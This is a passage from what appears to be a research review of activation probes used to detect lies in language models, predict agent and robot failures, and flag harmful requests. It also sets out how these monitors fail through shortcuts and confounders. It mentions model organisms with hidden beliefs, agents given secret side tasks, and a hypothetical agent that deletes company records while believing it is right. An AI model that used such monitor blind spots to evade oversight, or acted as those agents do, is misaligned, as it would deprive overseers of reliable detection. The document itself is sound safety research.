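The Did-You-Lie probe's small size is unlikely to be the main reason for its lower score. It uses a follow-up, and with a follow-up added and the reasoning removed, the linear ensemble's median on the shared organisms is 0.89, almost the same as the axial probe's. Capacity appeared to matter more when Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the denial directly, where single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer, well below 0.94. Using only one layer may have lowered the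 Did-You-Lie probe's score, especially because Cooney and colleagues chose that layer on prompted lies.

The single-layer results also limit how much the training data can explain. A linear probe trained on FIBS beats the Did-You-Lie probe by 0.11 at the best layer and does no better at the worst layer. The 0.11 gain is somewhat inflated, because the best layer was picked using the test rows.

The self-report result suggests that the test design affects the scores. On the rows used by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the organisms' own answer probabilities have a median AUROC of 0.91 on the seven shared organisms, without any probe or training data. So neither FIBS nor a large probe is necessary to do well on that test. The rows may be easier, perhaps because of the choice of honest examples, or comparing "Yes" with "No" may be an unusually good way to ask. Cooney and colleagues did not include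 this baseline among their four detectors. Their average may also be lower because of the Qwen3.5 organisms, since the gender organisms built on that model acted on their beliefs less consistently.

The easiest useful experiment would be to compute the same self-report on Cooney and colleagues' test questions. A score near 0.9 would mean that their questions are no harder and that the Did-You-Lie probe misses information that the self-report captures. A score near 0.75 would mean that the two tests differ in difficulty.

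A full comparison would test every combination of the two training sets, the two kinds of probe and the two sets of questions, using the same organisms with all reasoning removed. It should also shrink FIBS to the size of the city dataset, to separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount, and report recall at a false positive rate fixed on separate data. If the FIBS probes still did better on both sets of questions, the optimistic reading would be right for these organisms. Answering the broader question would require organisms that act on a hidden belief without ever stating it in their reasoning.

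### One probe or several

The label "lie" may also cover several things that a model represents differently. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied Apollo-style probes, which are trained on factual statements that each appear once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The last five tokens are excluded so that the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.

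One experiment compared 2,000 probes trained on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions, which define deception in the training prompt, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

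| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original, generic instructions | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best deception-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last row is too optimistic as a forecast, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe after seeing its test results. Some of the specialization is real, since the probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test data for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Many probes worked well on several kinds of deception, and the scores of six of the 16 were closely correlated, so the probes probably detect only a few distinct signals.

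This is good evidence against relying on one narrow contrast, but weaker evidence against a general detector, because even the best single probe in the study was trained on only one pair of instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one probe on 28 families, and it worked on agents, political falsehoods and most hidden goals. However, more varied training data does not always help. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' varied contrasts, its median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception fell from 0.84 to 0.81. A developer worried about one kind of deception should test both a general probe and a targeted one on examples of that kind.

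### Harm without a lie

Lie probes, whether general or targeted, should not be expected to flag a model that believes its harmful conduct is right. Suppose an agent deletes a company's records because it believes that this protects the public, and says so when asked. It says nothing it believes is false, so the correct label is 0. Cooney and colleagues note that training could also produce a model that is not aware enough of its harmful goals to report them, even if it were honest.

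The follow-up question affects how many such cases a probe could catch. An agent that approves of its own conduct could sincerely answer "No" to "Did you take any actions misaligned to the user's intent?", but would find that harder with the factual question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" On SHADE-Arena, a question about a hidden side task gave the highest AUROC in 29 of 36 combinations of model and probe, while the question about intent did so in only 1. Those agents had explicit secret instructions, so the result is weak evidence about sincere ones, but it is another reason to prefer factual questions. A lie probe would still give a low score to an agent that openly admits the deletion, so catching that agent requires labels for the harmful action itself.

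## Datasets labelled by what the system went on to do

An outcome label records what happened, so it doesn't require a judgment about what a model believes. Researchers run the system, save its internal signals at a chosen moment, and label them with the result once the run ends. For a coding agent, they might save the activations at the end of the fifth turn and run the project's tests after the agent finishes. If the tests fail, those activations get the label 1. A probe trained on many such examples estimates the chance of failure while the agent is still working, when someone could stop it or help.

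### Collecting outcomes

An early reading leaves more time to act, but it usually contains less information about the result. It also has to come at a point that a monitor can identify during the run. A monitor can't identify the quarter mark, because a run's length isn't known until it ends. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published failure predictor for coding agents and tested it both at the quarter mark and after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the quarter mark and 0.566 after the fixed number of turns. The run's final length alone gave 0.614, so the higher score probably came from information about when the run would end.

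Researchers also have to decide how many times to run each task. If an agent attempts a task once and fails, the task may be too hard for it or this attempt may have gone wrong. Repeated runs can separate the two explanations, but only on tasks with mixed outcomes, meaning at least one success and one failure. If the agent succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that $r$ runs include both outcomes is

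$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$$

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance that its runs include both a success and a failure is 18% with two runs, 34% with four and 65% with ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a dataset in which two open models had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. One model had mixed outcomes on 41% of the tasks and the other on 35%.

A program or another model can judge the outcome. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the right state, regardless of what the agent tells the customer. The study also used the language model Mistral-24B to judge whether each run had succeeded, and the model labelled 99% of them failures. Ranking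 the runs by the probability it assigned to that label produced an AUROC of 0.433, slightly worse than chance. No simple program can check for behavior such as helping with a harmful request, so researchers usually have to rely on a trained classifier or a language model.

Exclusions also affect what a score means. Tillman and Mossing kept only questions with five right or five wrong answers, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves no question with both a good and a bad attempt to compare. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed hidden states, they left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens because the activations needed too much memory. For one model, this reduced the number of tasks with mixed outcomes from 203 to 142. Runs that end early are also missing from later readings. In another of their collections, with about 80,000 runs, 63,657 were available at turn 10 and 35,554 at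 turn 20.

### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic chains, the same text has both a construction label and an outcome label. A program uses 12 templates to generate 500 word problems of two to four steps each. It calculates every intermediate result, so no human or language model has to label the data. Each problem has a clean version and up to three versions in which one of the assistant's earlier answers is wrong.

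| Version | Traces |
|---|---|
| Clean | 500 |
| Error in step 1 | 500 |
| Error in step 2 | 250 |
| Error in step 3 | 150 |
| Total | 1,400 |

The program can introduce five types of error: adding one to the correct value, using the wrong operation, giving the wrong unit, multiplying the value by ten, and using 100 − *p* percent in place of *p* percent. The later steps already in the transcript continue from the wrong value.

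The construction label says whether a trace contains an error. To get the outcome label, Goel and colleagues had the model finish both the clean and the corrupted version of a problem. The label is 1 if the model reached the right answer from the clean version and a wrong one from the corrupted version. They then calculated two AUROCs for the same probe score $s$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{detect}} = \Pr[\,s(\text{corrupted}) > s(\text{clean})\,]$$

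$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{fail}} = \Pr[\,s(\text{corrupted, label 1}) > s(\text{corrupted, label 0})\,]$$

Detection compares corrupted traces with clean ones, while failure prediction compares corrupted traces only with each other. An invented set of eight traces shows how much their results can differ.

| Traces | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 |
| Corrupted, and the error spoiled the answer | 0.91, 0.95 |
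| Corrupted, and the model recovered | 0.90, 0.96 |

Every corrupted trace scores above every clean one, so the detection AUROC is 1. Among the corrupted traces, the spoiled ones score higher than the unspoiled ones in two of the four comparisons, so the failure AUROC is 0.5. The two results share no comparisons, so reordering the four high scores could change the failure AUROC to anything from 0 to 1 without affecting the detection AUROC.

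The measured values were close to this invented case.

| Model | Detection AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The detection result is solid for this kind of text. When Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and type. In the two Qwen3-4B rows, detection barely changed when reasoning was turned on, even though the share of corrupted problems that the model solved fell from 27.9% to 1.2%.

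The failure result is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the probe was trained only on corruption labels, and one trained on failure labels might have found something in the same activations. Second, the outcome label is also 0 when the model would have been wrong anyway. Without reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, so most traces labelled 0 probably come from problems the model could not solve with or without the planted error. The near-chance result at predicting whether the planted error changed the outcome rests on the few cases where it did.

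Goel and colleagues also tried using the probe to improve the model's answers. In one test, the model redid the previous step whenever the probe fired. The probe then fired on 32% to 39% of the error traces instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve, so the planted error was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers. In another test, the model wrote several continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and changed no correct ones to wrong, but that is too few cases to support a firm conclusion.

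### What activations reveal about an answer before it appears

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so a probe can try to predict the answer at many points along the way. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict whether open reasoning models would comply with harmful requests.

1. The model receives a harmful request and writes its full reasoning.
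2. The researchers cut the reasoning after the first sentence, after the second, and so on to the end.
3. At each cut, the model writes a final answer as if it had stopped thinking there, and a classifier supplied with the benchmark labels that answer safe or unsafe.
4. The researchers save the activation at the last token before the cut.

A request with 50 sentences of reasoning therefore gives 50 labeled rows. Chan and colleagues compressed each activation to 50 numbers, trained a linear probe, and tested it on requests left out of its training data. They scored the probe with F1, which combines precision (the share of answers predicted safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe answers correctly predicted safe). The table gives F1 as a percentage for s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples.

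| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the rate of safe answers | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained on the same labels | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| The benchmark's harm classifier applied to the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The text can mislead a reader because a model may write that a request is illegal and should be refused, then give the instructions anyway. Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases. The students who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. GPT-4.1, given the same 100 examples, did worse than a probe trained on them.

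The probe's advantage was smaller on other models. On a reasoning model based on Llama-8B, its F1 on StrongReject was 58.0, compared with 52.4 for the best text method. But the text method scored higher on area under the precision-recall curve, 61.1 to 54.2, and that measure doesn't depend on a threshold. Some of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a threshold suited to this task, which the harm classifier had never trained on.

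The probe could also use the activation from 20 sentences into the reasoning to predict whether an answer written up to 50 sentences later would be safe.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which letter a model would finally choose on a multiple-choice question. They trained attention-weighted probes on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), cut off at different points. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, the probes predicted the final letter with high accuracy from the start, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning as text, could not identify an answer until later. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, both methods started near chance and improved gradually.

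This suggests that on easy questions the models had largely settled on an answer before reasoning. However, Boppana and colleagues told Gemini to report an answer only if the text indicated one, and otherwise to say "N/A". The gap between the two methods therefore measures how much the model had disclosed, not how well a reader could have guessed its answer. A strong reader could predict the model's answer to many easy questions by answering them itself. Interrupting the model and asking for its answer also worked early and needs no training data.

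Linear probes that used a single token were near chance at every layer and position, although the attention-weighted probes succeeded on the same activations. Failing to predict an outcome from one token is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

The probes were accurate enough to save computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped the models' reasoning once the probe's confidence was high, which cut the number of tokens generated by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

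### Agents that fail without an error

An agent can fail a task without producing an error message or doing anything harmful. In the main test set of Naagarajan and Streif, agents running on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. In most of the other 596, the agent gave up, often by handing the customer to a human.

Such runs are hard to label step by step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked, after every change to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 failures, or 11%, contained a step after which success was impossible. For the rest, the "failing step" in the dataset is where the agent gave up, usually at the end. On three sets of runs where giving up was common, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Labelling the whole run avoids this problem.

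Their detector needs no examples of failure. They calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations in successful runs and measured how far each step of a new run was from that mean:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation just before the agent acts at step $t$, and $d$ is its number of entries. If every entry were one standard deviation from its mean, $z_t$ would be 1. A run's score is its largest $z_t$.

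| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Internal distance | 0.787 |
| Internal distance after removing the effect of length | 0.679 |

To remove the effect of length, Naagarajan and Streif predicted each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The detector lost a good part of its performance but remained well above chance. The method inherently depends partly on length because it takes a maximum over steps. Correcting instead for the number of steps, which is the stronger baseline, might have reduced performance further. On 73 failures with no tool error, the AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720).

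A supervised probe trained on the same activations scored below the unsupervised distance, probably because there were so few successful runs. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 64 successes, a classifier can easily fit accidental differences, while the distance needs only a mean and standard deviation for each number. Calling the method label-free is slightly misleading, because someone still has to establish which runs succeeded. But successes are often easier to confirm than failures, and the method remained stable with as few as five successes.

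The internal distance was also less sensitive to which language model played the customer in τ-bench. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in that role with an open model, the AUROC of the text-based distance fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the internal distance rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

### Task difficulty as a confounder

A predictor can also score well by recognizing hard tasks, even with no information about how a particular run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two coding tasks from the Django web framework, which an agent ran ten times each.

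| Task | Successes | Failures | Risk score given to every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The risk score is the task's failure rate, so all ten runs of a task have the same score. The AUROC over all 20 runs compares each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes.

| Comparison | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy task | 81 | 81 |
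| Failure and success on the hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Failure and success on the easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, all comparisons are ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.5. The score is useful for choosing which task to attempt, but not for choosing which of the ten runs to stop.

In general, pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

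$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same task. In the example, $w$ is 18/100 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82. With more tasks, $w$ shrinks, to about 0.0007 for one of the models that attempted 500 tasks ten times each. For that model, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC if the comparisons between tasks stayed the same.

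With one run per task, $w$ is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that a pooled AUROC from such data, however high, cannot by itself show that a predictor has information about the run. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first few tokens of reasoning whether a model will solve a math problem. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across problems and 0.496 between attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the text of the attempt reached 0.873. A probe designed to compare attempts at the same problem found a small signal, mostly in three problems that the model rarely failed.

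Results for agents are similar early in a run. The next table comes from about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models. The difficulty score is the failure rate of the same model's other runs on the task. The remaining rows are predictors that use the agent's text and behavior up to a given turn.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score, no information about the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
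| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The run therefore becomes informative, but slowly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found nearly the same rise up to turn 10 when they followed only runs that lasted at least ten turns, so the improvement is not just a result of short runs dropping out. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker agents. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and no better than chance for the two strongest.

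Internal signals did not do better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the saved runs of the two open models and trained linear probes on the activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. The Laguna data rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or higher for these probes, but not a weaker signal. However, the probes used only the last token, and Boppana and colleagues found that this design failed where attention-weighted probes succeeded. The test is worth repeating with a probe that pools over the whole run.

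These results conflict with a more optimistic study of agents, *Doomed from the Start* (2026). After one round on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, its hidden-state probes predicted eventual failure with AUROCs of 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. Task difficulty could account for much of this, because the scores are pooled across tasks. But some of the signal may be real, since the agents were small and the failures of small agents seem easiest to predict. Running each task several times and reporting the within-task AUROC would settle the question.

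Difficulty may also explain part of the result for unsafe answers. A model refuses some harmful requests almost every time and complies with others almost every time, and Chan and colleagues score answers to many requests together. The equivalent of the difficulty score would be each request's rate of unsafe answers. Their dataset could support a stricter test within single requests, because a request's label can change as the reasoning gets longer. The test would have to compare answers after similar amounts of reasoning, since otherwise a probe could succeed by tracking length.

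When a dataset combines runs from several models, model ability becomes another confounder. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, trained predictors on the text of coding runs by seven models that each attempted 500 software issues once. The predictors' pooled AUROC was 0.62 to 0.63, while predicting failure from the share of 16 other models that failed the same issue gave 0.92. When two models attempted the same issue and only one succeeded, the predictors usually rated the stronger model's run as more likely to succeed. When the stronger model had failed, they therefore identified the failed run less often than chance (AUROC 0.42). They had apparently learned to recognize the models from their text. A probe trained on a single model's activations avoids this confounder, but not task difficulty.

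What an operator can usefully do about an alarm depends on the cause of the failure. In the Django example, nine of the ten failures are on the hard task, where another attempt has about a 10% chance of success. The difficulty score flags those nine and misses the failure on the easy task, which another attempt would fix about 90% of the time. If an operator retried every flagged run, most of the retries would fail too.

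Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to estimate how accurate a monitor would have to be for stopping runs early to be worthwhile. For Laguna-XS.2, the required within-task AUROC was about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Information about task difficulty was much more useful. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 162 tasks when a policy chose them by expected success and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. However, the policy learned difficulty partly from the other model's results. It also used each task's average token use across all the recorded runs, which a developer would not have for new tasks.

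### Robots and the point of no return

For a robot, a correct warning can still come too late. Two studies ran OpenVLA in simulation on LIBERO-10, a set of household tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, labeled individual steps by how soon a failure followed. They dated a failure to the first dropped object, wrong object or stall, or to the time limit if none of these occurred. For training, they used the 20 steps before a failure as positive examples and steps more than 60 before it as negative examples. They left out the steps in between, where the right label is unclear.

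When Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, the share of successful runs fell from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. But most of the other steps came earlier, so a probe that only tracked how far the run had progressed could also score well. The training and test runs also shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of scores from undisturbed runs exceeded it, and the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. They describe the result as retrospective separability, not as prediction on new runs.

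In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) compared the timing of warnings with their estimate of the point of no return, after which the robot can no longer complete the task.

1. They restored the simulator to a saved moment in a failed run.
2. From there, they let OpenVLA continue four times. It had always chosen its most likely action in the original run, so they sampled its actions this time to avoid repeating the same failure.
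3. The share of continuations that succeeded was the estimated chance of recovery.
4. The point of no return was the earliest tested moment from which this estimate stayed at or below 0.1. With four continuations, that means none of them succeeded.

They trained one predictor on the raw activations and another on sparse features, which came from a second network trained to describe each activation using at most 64 of 2,048 learned features. Before the point of no return, the AUROC was 0.71 for sparse features (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 for raw activations (0.57 to 0.74). The intervals overlap heavily, and the comparison included only 25 failures. Over all moments in the test runs, the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80, so there is little reason to think that sparse features contain more information about failure than raw activations do.

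Task difficulty is a serious concern here too. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of its attempts at the moka pot task and 80% of its attempts at putting a book in a caddy. Ranking the 500 runs by their task's success rate, with no other information about each run, gives an AUROC of 0.70. The predictor's 0.71 before the point of no return is therefore not clear evidence that it detects anything beyond the task, although the two figures are not exactly comparable because the 0.71 comes from a smaller set of runs. There were 50 runs of each task, so a within-task comparison would be possible.

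The point of no return is uncertain. If the true chance of recovery is 25%, all four continuations still fail 32% of the time. Continuations that start late can also fail because time runs out, so Rogers and colleagues excluded failures whose estimated point came after step 420 of 520. Sampling the actions also changes the robot's behavior. It sometimes freed an arm that would have stayed stuck and sometimes made the robot drop an object. The estimate applies only to recovery by OpenVLA, and a person who took over might rescue a run that OpenVLA could not.

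With these limits, Rogers and colleagues calculated how often an alarm would come in time.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Even at the strictest threshold, about one in seven successful runs triggered an alarm, while two thirds of failed runs reached the point of no return without triggering one.

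## Tests for shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being the property of interest. For example, task difficulty and run length can raise a failure predictor's score without revealing anything about the run itself. Because training rewards a probe only for predicting the label, the probe will use any shortcut that helps.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the word "virus" appears in 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

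| | Contains "virus" | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 900 |

A detector that only looks for the word gives a score of 1 to requests that contain it and 0 to the rest. Out of a million pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, it ranks the harmful one higher in 900 × 900 = 810,000. Another 180,000 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.90. If the word appears in a share $p$ of positives and $q$ of negatives,

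$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + p - q}{2}$$

A random split does not reveal the shortcut, because the test rows have the same imbalance as the training rows. In a virology laboratory, where perhaps 80% of harmless requests contain the word, the detector would flag all of those requests and its AUROC would be 0.55. On a test set with the training shares reversed, its AUROC would be 0.10. A score far below 0.5 on a reversed test set is therefore good evidence that a probe relies on the shortcut.

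| Shortcut | How it gets into the data | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Harmful requests name pathogens and harmless ones don't | A microbiologist asks about the same pathogen |
| Length | False answers are longer than correct ones | All answers are one sentence long |
| Topic or format | Positives come from exams and negatives from chats | A user pastes in an exam question |
| Instruction to lie | Researchers tell the model to lie to get positives | The model lies without being told to |
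| Authorship | One model writes the positives and another the negatives | One model writes everything |

Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for authorship in FIBS, but many other datasets have no such control.

### Sensitive words in harmless requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests in one public dataset from ordinary requests in another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same two datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

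GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes had learned phrasing and vocabulary that harmful requests tend to share.

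When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, the probes correctly labeled 83% to 100% of them harmless. Wang and colleagues say this confirms that the probes depend on phrasing, but a probe that labels anything in GPT-4o's style harmless would produce the same result. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the harmful requests too would distinguish the two explanations.

The probes also did badly on harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. The test used a fixed threshold and included no harmless requests, so the probe might still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

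Technical vocabulary is a harder problem, because an expert and an attacker may need the same terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied streaming probes, which score a conversation while the model is still writing. Its main baseline, the CC++ probe, smooths token scores over windows of 16 tokens. Training for this probe gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight.

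To test for reliance on keywords, Claude wrote prompts that placed 64 terms associated with biological weapons in innocent settings such as crossword clues, translations and code comments. The test used only the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC with these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. A fine-tuned language-model classifier also did worse, so replacing a probe with a text classifier would not solve the problem.

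As a remedy, He and colleagues make two changes to training. The first replaces the weighting toward the highest-scoring windows with a plain average of the eight highest scores. The second penalizes uneven window scores within harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes. They don't apply this penalty to harmful conversations because real evidence of harm can be scattered.

The main measure of the effect was log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest ones. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 65% to 79% with the first change and to 82% with both. The keyword test used standard AUROC, which rose by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively, on the ordinary biology tests. The larger gain on keyword prompts suggests that the remedy reduces reliance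 on single words.

A single word can still set off the alarm, although He and colleagues explain that several windows now have to support it. The windows overlap, and each token appears in up to 16 of them. If one word scores +31 and every other token scores −1, each window containing the word averages (31 − 15) / 16 = +1. All eight of the highest windows can contain that word, so their average is also +1. The improvement therefore probably comes from the penalty and from other effects of the new objective on training.

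The probes still raise false alarms on long expert conversations full of technical terms, and most of the probes flagged players asking for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease.

### The instruction to lie

Researchers usually get lies by telling a model to lie, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates deceptive answers that followed an added instruction from spontaneous ones. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception. On spontaneous deception, the detector trained on-policy had an AUROC of 0.61 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.72 on a 70-billion-parameter one, while the other detector had 0.54 and 0.53. Spontaneous deception may also be subtler, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

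In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more directly. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept the 1,486 questions that every model answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona, giving 8,916 answers.

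The test labels the persona's answers as lies because the default assistant would reject them. This is reasonable for safety, since a user receives the same false information whether or not role-play counts as lying. But a probe that treats role-play as sincere will score badly, even though that view of lying is defensible.

In the first test, each answer comes after the prompt that produced it. The persona prompt appears only before false answers, so a probe can succeed by detecting the persona. In the second test, both true and false answers come after the persona prompt, which removes this shortcut.

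Three smaller tests each reverse a suspected shortcut. In the test for compliance, the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the true answer breaks the instruction. Of the other two tests, one makes the false answer more probable and the other makes it match what a character privately believes.

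The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for eight earlier probes, a chat version of one of them, and a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| Probe | What separates the two classes in its training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
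| Truth, chat version | The same statements, written as a model's replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| DolusChat | True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| RepE | An instruction to be honest or untruthful, before the same true facts | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Apollo, instructions | Nearly the same, with "dishonest" for "untruthful" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play | Stories in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
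| Did-You-Lie | Instructions to answer honestly or deceptively, then a question about lying | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Helpful AI | "Yes" and "no" to one question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Self-description | "Yes" and "No" to one question, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| New probe | True and false statements, plus questions where the instruction demands the false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

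The training data explains much of the pattern. In the datasets for RepE, the two Apollo probes and Did-You-Lie, the prompt itself separates honest from deceptive examples. All four probes did worse on Llama and two Gemma models when both answers followed the persona prompt. RepE fell from 0.98 to 0.20 on Gemma 3. DolusChat, whose true and false training answers follow the same prompt, stayed at 0.90 or above in the shared-prompt test on all three models. The chat version of the truth probe also has matched prompts, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on Gemma 4, so matching the prompts does not always prevent a drop.

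In the shared-prompt test, the persona would not normally write the true answers, and this unfamiliar text might confuse a probe. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC was then 0.99, so unfamiliar text was not its main problem.

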